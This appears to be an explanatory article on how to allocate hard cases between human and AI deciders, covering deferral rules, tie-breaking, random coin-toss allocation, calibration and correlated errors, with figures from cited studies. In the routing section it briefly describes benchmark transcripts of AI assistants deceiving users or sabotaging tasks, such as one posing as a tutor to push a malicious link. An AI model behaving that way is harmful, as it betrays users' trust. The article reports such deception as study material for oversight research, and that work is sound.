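# Who should decide when human and AI both struggle: random tie-breaking and its alternatives

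## What makes a case hard for both the human and the machine?

Many organisations divide decisions between people and AI systems. On a content-moderation platform, for example, software removes the obvious violations and human moderators review the rest. The usual principle is to give each case to whichever party is more likely to get it right. This works well when at least one of them is good at the case, but it helps much less when both are poor at it. The designer then needs another way to choose who decides, such as picking at random, comparing confidence, or calling in another person.

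Wildlife photographs from the Serengeti are a simple example. Conservation projects leave motion-triggered cameras there, and about seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the trigger. Most pictures are easy to sort into those with animals and those without, but a few have a herd on the horizon, a camouflaged animal, or part of one at the edge of the frame. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a system in which a model sorted the pictures and referred those with scores in a doubtful range to people. It referred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test pictures. The model's own answer was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it referred, where guessing would be right about half the time.

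People also struggled with these pictures. The researchers showed 80 of them to 198 online participants and varied what they told each participant about the model from picture to picture. Without any information about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time. On the wider set used to tune the system, a single volunteer had scored 96.1% and the model 97.2%. Inexperience may explain some of the drop, since the participants were not the Serengeti volunteers, but neither people nor the model are bad at the task in general. A *hard case* is one on which the human and the machine are each likely to err often, however well they do on other cases.

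### Where the difficulty comes from

The distant-herd picture is hard because it lacks the pixels that would settle the question. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) lists missing information as one of two main sources of uncertainty. The other is a poor understanding of how the problem is structured and what the available actions would do. Uncertainty makes both people and machines slower and less accurate.

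*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) probably contains another case of missing information. Human raters and AI models had to say which of two chatbot replies an earlier user had preferred, but they couldn't see the preceding conversation, which the user had seen. Committees of three raters picked the preferred reply 46.1% of the time, and two AI models did so 53.4% and 48.8% of the time, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

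Other cases are hard because they require rare knowledge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested lay raters and GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems. The raters' majority answer was right on 12.5% of the questions and the model's answer on 19.3%. A specialist or a stronger model might find some of those questions easy, so whether a case is hard for both depends on the particular human and machine.

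A case's difficulty can also change within a day, and a scan that is routine in the morning may be hard by evening. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, object that most work on dividing cases between humans and machines treats the human's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and bias shift it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with a typical load of 50.

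### The deferral rule

*Deferral* means that the machine passes a case to the human instead of deciding it. The party whose answer becomes the decision is the *decider*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out which policy makes the fewest errors when one of these two parties must decide (leaving aside the option of not deciding at all). Write x for everything the machine can observe about the case. Then send the case to the human if

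P(human right | x) > P(machine right | x)

and let the machine decide otherwise. The left side is the share of cases looking like x that the human gets right. The right side is the probability of the likeliest label: if "animal" has a probability of 0.58 and "empty" 0.42, a machine that answers "animal" has a 0.58 chance of being right. The proof is short. Whoever decides, the expected error is one minus that party's chance of being right, so the best policy takes the larger chance at every x. An older rule, which Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, is the special case in which the human's accuracy is a known constant.

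If the two chances are equal, the human and the machine have the same expected error, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Who gets the case then depends on how the inequality is written. Mozannar and Sontag wrote the condition for deferral with "less than or equal to", which sends exact ties to the human. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) restated it with a strict "less than", which leaves them with the machine.

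That holds for true probabilities, which no working system has. One of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested compared the agreement among three human raters with the agreement among five answers from the same model, and took the more unanimous side. When both sides were unanimous, it chose the model's answer. On tasks where a household robot ought to refuse an unsafe instruction, this default discarded 39 correct human judgements when the raters were compared with one model and 18 with another. Two equal scores can therefore come with unequal chances of being right. The counts don't show that the human should win such ties, because they leave out any correct model answers that the default kept. Xu and colleagues compared confidence using a rule that gave ties to the human.

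A *tie*, then, is better understood as a case where the available evidence does not favour either party as decider. The two are rarely exactly equal, but the evidence is often too thin to separate them. Suppose a system has data on only 20 similar pictures, and the human was right on 10 of them and the machine on 11. The rule picks the machine, but one more mistake by the machine would have erased its lead.

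The human's side of the inequality is usually harder to estimate. Every data point takes a person's time, and the person may be more tired today than when the data were collected. The estimation method can also introduce errors. Mozannar and Sontag's method uses a network that divides its output among the possible labels and an extra option, "defer". If s is the share on "defer", the estimate of the human's accuracy is s/(1 − s). If an overconfident network puts 0.6 on "defer", the estimate is 150%. Cao and colleagues point out that capping such an estimate at 100% still leaves it far too high.

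This is a failure of *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A calibrated party is right on seven in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

The rule is also limited because it conditions on x, which contains only what the machine can access. More data of the same kind would not remove this limit. Mozannar and Sontag note that the human may have side-information, for instance because privacy rules keep part of a file from the machine. The human and the machine may therefore appear tied given x even when the human knows the deciding fact.

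### A hundred hard cases

In an invented example, the human and the machine separately judge 100 hard cases, each with two possible answers.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Human wrong | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The human is right on the 30 cases that both get right and the 20 that only the human gets right, for an accuracy of 50%. The machine is right on the same 30 and on 25 that only it gets right, for an accuracy of 55%. A chooser who picks a correct party whenever there is one would score 30 + 20 + 25 = 75%. No chooser can get the remaining 25 cases right, because both available answers are wrong.

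*Complementarity* means that the combined system is more accurate than either party alone. Here that requires more than 55%, and choosing between the parties can add at most 20 points. In Shi and colleagues' general formula, the largest possible gain over the better party is the smaller of the two "only one is right" cells. *Random tie-breaking* means picking the decider by lot, with fixed odds, on tied cases. If it treats all hundred cases as tied, it falls short of complementarity, since a fair coin would average 52.5%, midway between the two parties' accuracies.

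The machine's five-point lead does not by itself show that it should be the decider. If the hundred cases were a random sample from a larger stock, the standard error of the lead would be the square root of (0.20 + 0.25 − 0.05²)/100, or about 6.7 points, which is larger than the lead itself. For the lead to reach twice its standard error at the same proportions, the sample would need about 700 hard cases with known correct answers, and few systems will have that many.

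Real data can show a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items to test human and AI oversight, choosing tasks on which both make mistakes. Committees of three human raters were right on 62.5% of items and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22.0%.

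### Equal accuracy, disagreement and shared failure

The human and the machine may be equally accurate, they may disagree, or they may both be wrong. People easily confuse these three situations, which call for different remedies, and describe them all as "both are unsure".

Equal expected accuracy over many similar cases doesn't tell us whether the human and the machine fail on the same ones. For example, the human might be right on 50 of 100 cases and the machine on 55. If the machine is right wherever the human is, plus five more times, both are wrong on 45 cases. A perfect chooser, who picks the correct party whenever there is one, then gets 55%, no better than the machine alone, and the choice of decider matters on only five cases. If the two overlap as little as possible, both are right on five cases and exactly one is right on each of the other 95. The perfect chooser then gets 100%,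 and the choice of decider matters on 95 cases.

The human and the machine disagree when they give different answers to the same case, which happens 20 + 25 = 45 times in the original table. When there are only two possible answers, disagreement guarantees that exactly one of the two parties is right, but with three or more possible answers, both can be wrong.

A *shared failure* is a case that both the human and the machine get wrong, so choosing between them cannot help. In a task with two possible answers, it looks like consensus because both give the same wrong answer. The human and the machine agree on 55 of the 100 cases, and they are right in only 30 of those 55, or 55%. A designer who treats agreement as a sign of safety will therefore be badly misled on cases like these.

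Shared failures also tend to be more common than the separate error rates would suggest. If errors were independent, both parties would be wrong on 50% × 45% = 22.5% of the invented cases, but the table has 25%. The gap is much wider in the data of Shi and colleagues, where both were wrong in 22% of cases, compared with about 13% expected under independence. The same pattern appears in the Serengeti experiment, where an animal too far away for the classifier to identify is often too far away for the volunteer too. Bondi and colleagues report that participants who saw pictures without the model's answer were right 66.3% of the time where the model was right, but only 50.5% of the time where it was wrong.

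When the human and the AI are both wrong, the team cannot correct the error by choosing between their answers. The account of complementarity in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for the two to exchange information and then settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

### Choosing before and after the answers are in

*Allocation* is choosing who decides before anyone has compared the two answers, as the deferral rule does. *Arbitration* is choosing between two answers that disagree. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make nearly the same distinction between delegation, where only one party produces the final judgement, and the integration of two existing judgements.

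Allocation can spare the human every case that goes to the machine, whereas arbitration needs both to answer all hundred cases to find the 45 on which they disagree.

The evidence also differs. Before the comparison, the human is right in 50% of cases and the machine in 55%. Once the two have disagreed, the 55 cases of agreement drop out. Of the remaining 45, the human is right on 20 (44%) and the machine on 25 (56%), so the machine's lead grows from five percentage points to eleven. In other tables, whichever is less accurate overall can be more accurate in some recognisable kind of dispute, so a sound allocation rule can be a bad guide to arbitration.

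Arbitration can also use a *human tiebreaker*, a second person who decides when the first person and the machine disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studied this arrangement on ten datasets, where the first person and the machine disagreed in about 33% of cases on average. In a task with two possible answers, a tiebreaker who sees only disagreements cannot correct a case that the first person and the machine both got wrong, because they gave the same answer. Campagner and colleagues describe a family of methods that accept any answer the two parties agree on, all of which have this limit.

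This arithmetic assumes that the human and the machine each answered without seeing the other's answer. Many systems show the machine's answer to the human first, and some use *selective disclosure*, showing it only on some cases. Once the human has seen it, the human's 50% is no longer fixed. A case can then move between the "human right" and "human wrong" rows of the table, but it stays in the same column because the machine's answer doesn't change.

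The perfect chooser's 75% is the most any arbiter can achieve by choosing between the human and the machine. Reaching it would require always knowing which of them is right in a dispute. With two possible answers, an arbiter who knew that would already know the correct answer and would not need either of them on that case. How far a real arbiter can improve on 55% depends on whether it has evidence about the disputed cases that the human and the machine did not already use.

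## Can a system tell in advance that both will struggle?

Before a system can treat hard cases differently, it has to predict whether the machine is likely to err on a case and whether the human is too. Most machines can attach a confidence score to an answer, which a designer can use to predict the machine's errors. For the human, the simplest assumption is that the person will do about as well as usual.

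Xu and colleagues tested how well such a system can work using confidence scores, and their data show why the assumption about the person matters so much.

### Routing by confidence

The researchers assembled 1,886 items from nine sources. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Search contain factual questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam test expert academic knowledge, QuALITY tests comprehension of long stories, and BIG-Bench supplies reasoning puzzles. The other three sources (Hidden Agenda, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies) are transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user or sabotaging a task, and the rater judges whether its behaviour is suspicious. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of the SimpleQA Verified items right, which left almost no room for improvement, so the researchers dropped that source from the routing experiments, leaving 1,586 items.

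The researchers recruited 424 online workers and kept the answers of the 420 who passed attention checks. The workers had experience evaluating AI output but were not subject specialists. They could search the web and consult AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone. Each item received three to five human answers, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran the model 20 times on every item, and each run's output included an answer and a confidence rating. They used the most common answer as the model's final answer and averaged the confidence ratings from the runs that gave it.

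The researchers then corrected the human and machine scores on 40% of the items, replacing each raw score with the accuracy they had observed at about that score. They kept the remaining 952 items for testing and compared four rules:

- Use the machine's answer if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the human's.
- Use the human's answer only if the human's confidence is above one threshold and the machine's is below another.
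- Use the human's answer only if the machine's confidence is below a threshold and also no higher than the human's.
- Use the answer with the higher confidence, with no threshold at all.

To set the thresholds, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept whichever gave the highest combined accuracy on the first 40% of items. They did this separately for each source, but pooled the three small deception sets. They tested the fourth rule only on a smaller set of items, described below. Only the first rule can be used for allocation, because the other three need the human's confidence in an answer already given.

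The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority of three people on 49.9%. The first rule scored 69.2%, and the second and third 69.3%. The best gain was 0.4 percentage points, or four items out of 952. Under the two-threshold rule, three of the four items came from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. The researchers estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

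### What the confidence score picked up

The model's average confidence differed according to who was right:

| | Items | Share | Mean AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the humans right | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

Routing can gain only on the 85 items in the third row, and the system sent just nine of them to the humans. Since the net gain was four, it must have replaced about five correct machine answers with wrong human ones. The other 76 items stayed with the machine because its confidence in its wrong answers averaged 0.70. Even a threshold chosen on the test items themselves would have reached only 69.5%.

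The model's confidence was lowest, on average, where both the human and the model were wrong. A low score was therefore a better sign of a shared failure than of a case the human should take. This helps identify hard cases, but not choose who should decide them. The scores also overlapped a great deal between groups, and Xu and colleagues describe the model's confidence as similarly distributed over its right and wrong answers.

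Their detailed figures are more mixed. One measure of separation is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score would give 50%. On 191 items from all eight sources, the best version of the model's confidence reached about 81%, which is respectable. On the 306 deception transcripts, none of the 39 versions they tried did appreciably better than 50%. Recalibration cannot fix a score like that, because it changes the confidence numbers but preserves their order, and here the order isn't useful.

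People also had the most to add on the deception sets, which made up 19.3% of the test items but contained 28 of the 85 that only the humans got right. In Hidden Agenda, people caught assistants that used social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. In FACTS Search, all 12 items that only the humans got right needed a single lookup, and the model did better on questions that chain several facts together. The kind of question might therefore be a better predictor of who will fail than confidence is. But the researchers found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, and they haven't yet tested a rule based on them.

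### Deferring the least confident cases

Xu and colleagues next took the 10% of items from each source on which the model was least confident, or 20% for BIG-Bench. This gave 191 items, 122 of them in the test set. The model was right on 37.7% of those 122, and an individual person on 28.4%.

A designer might know that the model is right on 37.7% of these 122 items but have only an overall accuracy figure for people. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time across the full test set, so the designer would defer these items to people. This is Chow's older rule, which uses a constant for human accuracy. The constant is wrong here because the items that were hard for the model were also hard for people, whose accuracy on them was 15 points lower. Deferring all 122 would have lowered accuracy on them by 9.3 points compared with leaving them to the model.

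The model was right on 46 of the items and wrong on 76. An individual was right, on average, on 20 of the items the model got right and 15 of those it got wrong. Handing every item to that person would therefore correct 15 of the model's errors but lose 26 of its correct answers, a net loss of 11.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The researchers' statistical model found no significant difference between individuals and the AI on these items, and three-person majorities scored 35.2%, only three items behind the AI. These results support the conclusion that blanket deferral brought no benefit better than they support any estimate of its harm. The best selective rule used three-person majorities and reached 41.8%, five items better than the AI alone. That difference wasn't significant either, and the rule's score is inflated because it was chosen as the best of several after the results were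 known.

The low-scoring items were harder than the test set as a whole. The AI and the three-person majority were both wrong on 46.7% of them, compared with 22.2% of the whole set.

### Two attempts to help

If both parties are weak on such items, perhaps a designer can make one of them stronger. Xu and colleagues tried two forms of help, each with a new group of participants. One group of 46 people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. In the other group, of 59 people, the model split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. People answered the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

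The table gives the accuracy of three-person majorities on the 122 items. Most rows rest on very few items.

| Source | Items | People alone | Two answers shown | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 37.5% | 56.2% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 28.3% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
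| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0.0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 57.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

Showing people two answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

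So the help mostly made people perform much like the AI, at greater expense. Even their slight lead over the AI is doubtful, because the model could search the web while preparing its suggestions, whereas the researchers describe the AI in the comparison as relying on what it learned in training.

Splitting questions up helped when each part could be answered on its own. For example, a FACTS Search question might need two separate lookups and a comparison, and people could do the lookups the model was unsure of. On QuALITY, the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so human judgement contributed little to the improvement, and the result equals the AI's own score. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two items, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles.

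The method failed completely on the deception transcripts. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the transcript into ten subtasks about gardening, the apparent topic, and none checked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. On some GPQA questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, sent none to a human, and still reached the wrong conclusion. The method brings in people only when the model's confidence is low, so it misses errors made with high confidence.

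All these figures come from one model, GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. It was not the strongest system available when the researchers collected their human answers, between November 2025 and February 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but the study doesn't show whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining errors. Specialists might also do much better than these participants on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

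### Do people know when they will fail?

A system could instead let the person choose which cases to hand over. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, tested this in three experiments with 1,506 participants. In the first, 449 online workers each classified 100 photographs, choosing from ten categories for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that the researchers counted among the best of its day.

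Some participants worked alone. Others could press a button to pass a picture to the AI, and they earned the same five cents if the AI was right. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers. A third group also worked alone, and the researchers later paired each of its 146 members with the AI in a simulation. In the simulation, the AI passed a picture to the person whenever its score fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

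The AI alone was right on 77% of the pictures, and people alone were right on 71.7%. People who could delegate reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone. When the AI delegated to people, accuracy rose to 87.0%, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

This rule also treats human accuracy as constant, but it worked. People must often have been able to handle the pictures that were hard for the classifier, since the ten-point gain means they corrected about ten more of its answers per hundred than they spoiled. On the low-confidence items of Xu and colleagues, human accuracy collapsed along with the model's. Depending on the task, a low machine score can therefore mean that a case is hard only for the machine or hard for people too. The designer can find out which only by measuring how people do on the low-scoring cases.

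People did not reliably delegate the pictures they most needed help with. Fügener and colleagues measured a picture's difficulty by the share of unaided participants who classified it correctly. Among pictures that at least 70% got right, people delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. Among the more difficult pictures, the study found no significant link between difficulty and delegation, though with only 100 pictures in all, it could have missed a weak one.

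Participants delegated the pictures they found hard, so reluctance to use the AI doesn't explain their poor delegation. But many difficult pictures looked easy to them, so they kept those and got them wrong. In the second experiment, feedback on their answers increased neither delegation nor accuracy. In the third, the researchers gave people a strategy of delegating when uncertain and otherwise answering themselves. People then delegated considerably more and performed as well as the AI, but no better. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a later paper on this research, attributes the poor delegation to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of one's own abilities.

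Someone who delegates to an AI also needs to estimate how good it is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people form this estimate. Its 240 participants each made 30 decisions across grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks.

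Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task rating its accuracy ten points higher than another participant did began the next task rating it three to four points higher. Participants also updated their opinion at roughly half the rate probability theory implies. Suppose a person expects 50% accuracy, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, and then sees the AI get eight of ten right. Their estimate should rise to (5 + 8)/20, or 65%, but at half the rate it would rise only to 57.5%.

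These beliefs influenced delegation more than people's confidence in themselves did. A person who moves from a task the AI does well to one it does badly may therefore keep delegating for some time, particularly if the new task has only a few cases. Biswas and colleagues used a simulated AI and had people either accept its output or act alone, so the rates may differ in longer exchanges with a real system. Still, people in the two sets of experiments misjudged both quantities that the deferral rule compares.

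### How far the errors coincide

In Xu and colleagues' data, as in Shi and colleagues', humans and AI failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Both were wrong on 22.2% of items, compared with an expected 15.6%. The human majority was right on 59% of the items that the model got right and on 29% of those it got wrong. Some of this overlap comes from pooling easy sources with difficult ones, and participants' use of AI tools may have added to it. Even so, Xu and colleagues' conclusion that human and AI errors are "systematically non-overlapping" fits a few sources, such as Hidden Agenda, much better than it fits the whole collection.

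Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out what overlapping errors cost a person who doesn't know how good the AI is. In their basic model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity, and each estimate contains some error. The person knows how reliable their own estimates are and how the two sets of estimates vary together. About the AI's link to the truth, they know only a minimum. They can be sure of gaining from the AI's estimate exactly when

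γ < δ × (variance of the human's errors / variance of the human's estimates)

δ is the smallest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's estimate and the truth, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's and the AI's errors. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When the inequality holds, the person can add a suitable fraction of the AI's estimate to their own and lower their average squared error in every scenario they consider possible. Otherwise, no such addition is guaranteed to help.

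When δ = 0.4, γ must be below 0.2 if half the variance in the person's estimates is error, and below 0.04 if only a tenth is. So the more accurate a person is, the less their mistakes can overlap with the AI's if they are to benefit safely from it. In hard cases, the person's estimates contain more error, which raises the limit on γ, but a missing fact that misleads both the person and the AI raises γ itself, making the condition harder to meet.

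The researchers compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to see which situation is typical. They had 7,383 human forecasts for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and the correlation between human and model errors there was 0.963 (1 would be a perfect correlation). For predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, it was 0.216. Part of the ForecastBench correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but for a designer these cases are still shared failures.

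Changing the model's instructions rarely removed the overlap. Byun and Wilder tried 12 combinations of prompt and task, and the correlation turned negative in only one, when they told the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments. This made the model's forecasts less accurate, but combining them with the human ones gave a slightly smaller error than the standard prompt did.

### When the human's reliability changes

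Estimates of human reliability also become outdated. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In their own analysis of a public set of image labels, they found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. An average over the whole session would underestimate their accuracy at the start and overestimate it at the end.

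Their remedy uses a recurrent network to decide when to defer. The network carries information forward from one case to the next, including whether the human was right when last consulted. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For the annotator with the largest gain, the system's accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time. For the annotator with the smallest gain, it was 94.8%, compared with 93.9%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, although 200 answers were too few to establish a gain for the third annotator.

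Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the human's correctness reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points, so when fatigue follows a regular course, a case's position in the session provides most of the useful information. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern seen in training. In the simulations, however, the expert's accuracy depended only on the time, not on the picture, whereas a tired person may lose most of their accuracy on difficult pictures.

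Feedback is also incomplete, because the system learns whether the human was right only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it won't see any evidence that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to find out, which means sometimes giving a case to the party that currently looks weaker.

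## What does a coin toss between them achieve?

Sometimes giving a case to the party that looks weaker costs accuracy. The cost is easiest to calculate when chance alone picks the decider.

### The average of two accuracies

Suppose the human decides with probability q and the machine with probability 1 − q, and the draw has nothing to do with the case. When both are right, the decision is right whoever makes it, and when both are wrong, neither choice helps. When only the human is right, the decision is right with probability q, and when only the machine is right, with probability 1 − q. In the invented table of 100 hard cases, both were right on 30, only the human on 20 and only the machine on 25. The expected number of right decisions is therefore

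30 + 20q + 25(1 − q)

Since 30 equals 30q + 30(1 − q), this is the same as 50q + 55(1 − q). The 50 and the 55 are the two parties' own totals, so in general

accuracy = q × (human accuracy) + (1 − q) × (machine accuracy)

Tossing a fair coin to choose between the human's answer and the AI's gives, on average, the mean of their two accuracies, here 52.5%. This holds for any number of possible answers, because the result depends only on how often each is right.

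Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) note in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that, for decisions with two possible answers, the expected score from a coin toss is the average of the two accuracies, however much the errors overlap. The overlap affects only how much the score varies. With accuracies of 50% and 55% over 100 cases, the toss can matter on as few as five cases or as many as 95, so the standard deviation of the score ranges from about one percentage point to about five.

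With a coin toss, only the partner's accuracy matters. Shi and colleagues compared committees of people with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview as partners for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The committees were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of eight datasets they correctly answered more of the items Sonnet got wrong than Gemini did. Someone who always chose the right answer when either partner had it would gain more on those seven datasets by pairing Sonnet with people, but a coin toss would score higher over the whole collection with Gemini because Gemini was more accurate.

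Tossing a coin to choose whether the human or the AI answers gives the same expected accuracy as having both answer and tossing a coin when they disagree, because the toss makes no difference when their answers agree. A designer who plans to use a coin might as well toss it first, since that requires half as many answers.

### What the coin costs

Always using the better party would score 55% on the invented table. A fair coin scores 2.5 points less, which is half the gap between the parties. If they were exactly tied, the coin would lose nothing. With other odds, the loss is the gap multiplied by the share of cases that go to the weaker party. Setting the odds in proportion to accuracy, at 50 to 55, gives only 52.6%. Accuracy changes linearly with q, so the best choice is always to give every case to the better party.

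Xu and colleagues' low-confidence items give a more realistic figure. Individuals scored 28.4% on them and the model scored 37.7%, so a fair coin toss between the two would average about 33%, nearly five points below the model. If three-person majorities replaced individuals, the coin toss would score just over one point below the model.

Often the designer doesn't know which party is better. Suppose the apparent leader really is better with probability p. For a given gap in accuracy, following the apparent leader loses (1 − p) × gap on average compared with following the better party, while a fair coin loses half the gap. Following the apparent leader therefore gets more answers right on average whenever p is above one half, even slightly. The coin does limit the average loss to half the gap if the apparent leader is actually worse, and there are reasons to randomise other than accuracy.

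A small overall gap can also hide large differences on particular kinds of case. Suppose the hundred cases are of two kinds, with 50 of each. The human gets 35 of the first kind right and 15 of the second, and the machine gets 20 and 35. The totals are still 50 and 55, and the coin still averages 52.5%. A system that could recognise the two kinds and give each to the better party would get 70% right. So a coin toss loses no accuracy only if the two parties are tied on every kind of case the system can tell apart.

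A coin toss is therefore a useful baseline. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) compares deferral methods with random routing, whose expected accuracy moves in a straight line from the machine's accuracy to the expert's as more cases go to the expert. In the invented table, randomly sending 40 of the 100 cases to the human would average 53% accuracy, so a deferral method that sends the same number should score higher.

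### Why a coin cannot beat both parties

Campagner and colleagues worked out what arbitration must do to achieve complementarity. If agreed answers stand, the combined system beats both parties exactly when two conditions hold:

- When the final decision sides with the human against the machine, the human is right more often than not. They call this *Human Correction*.
- When the final decision sides with the machine against the human, the machine is right more often than not. They call this *Algorithmic Correction*.

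The system needs Human Correction to beat the machine. Its final decisions differ from the machine's answers only where the human prevailed. When there are two possible answers, each of those cases either corrects a machine error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The system beats the machine only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Similarly, it needs Algorithmic Correction to beat the human.

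On average, a fair coin lets the human decide half of the 45 disagreements in the invented table. The human is right in 10 of these and wrong in 12.5, so Human Correction fails. The machine decides the other half and is right in 12.5 and wrong in 10, so Algorithmic Correction holds. Overall, the coin toss is more accurate than the human alone but less accurate than the machine alone.

Biasing the coin doesn't help, because at any odds the human wins the same fraction of the cases that only the human got right as of those that only the machine got right. Human Correction therefore requires the first group to be larger than the second, and Algorithmic Correction requires the reverse. If the groups are equal, neither condition is met, and the coin is only as accurate as either party alone.

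Campagner and colleagues allow rules that involve chance, provided the rule can also respond to the case at hand. A lottery that favoured the human more when the human was right could meet both conditions. But it would need evidence about the case, and a designer with that evidence would do better to pick the favoured party outright.

The conditions also set a minimum standard for any arbiter. In the invented table, an arbiter who leaves agreed answers alone must settle more than 25 of the 45 disagreements (55.6%) correctly to beat the machine. A coin toss settles an average of 22.5 correctly.

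### Clinicians compared with a coin

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five.

The researchers published counts for every combination of right and wrong answers. The coin column below is calculated from those counts and shows the average score from tossing a fair coin to choose between the clinician's first answer and the AI's. The counts cover all cases, not only hard ones.

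| Study | Judgements | Both wrong at first | Clinician's first answer | AI | Fair coin | Clinician's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 5.4% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| ECG | 840 | 20.1% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Spinal X-ray | 288 | 4.9% | 78.8% | 77.8% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding potential | 5,149 | 7.1% | 73.0% | 83.5% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
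| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 4,480 | 10.3% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 80.3% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 5.4% | 82.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 13.0% | 76.9% | 72.9% | 74.9% | 80.2% |

The coin scores higher than the clinicians' final decisions in the knee MRI and bleeding potential studies, and lower in the other five. It has a small lead in both: 15.5 decisions in the MRI study, where luck would typically move its total by about 11, and 18 in the bleeding study, where luck would typically move it by about 19. In both studies, leaving every case to the AI would have done better than either the coin or the clinicians.

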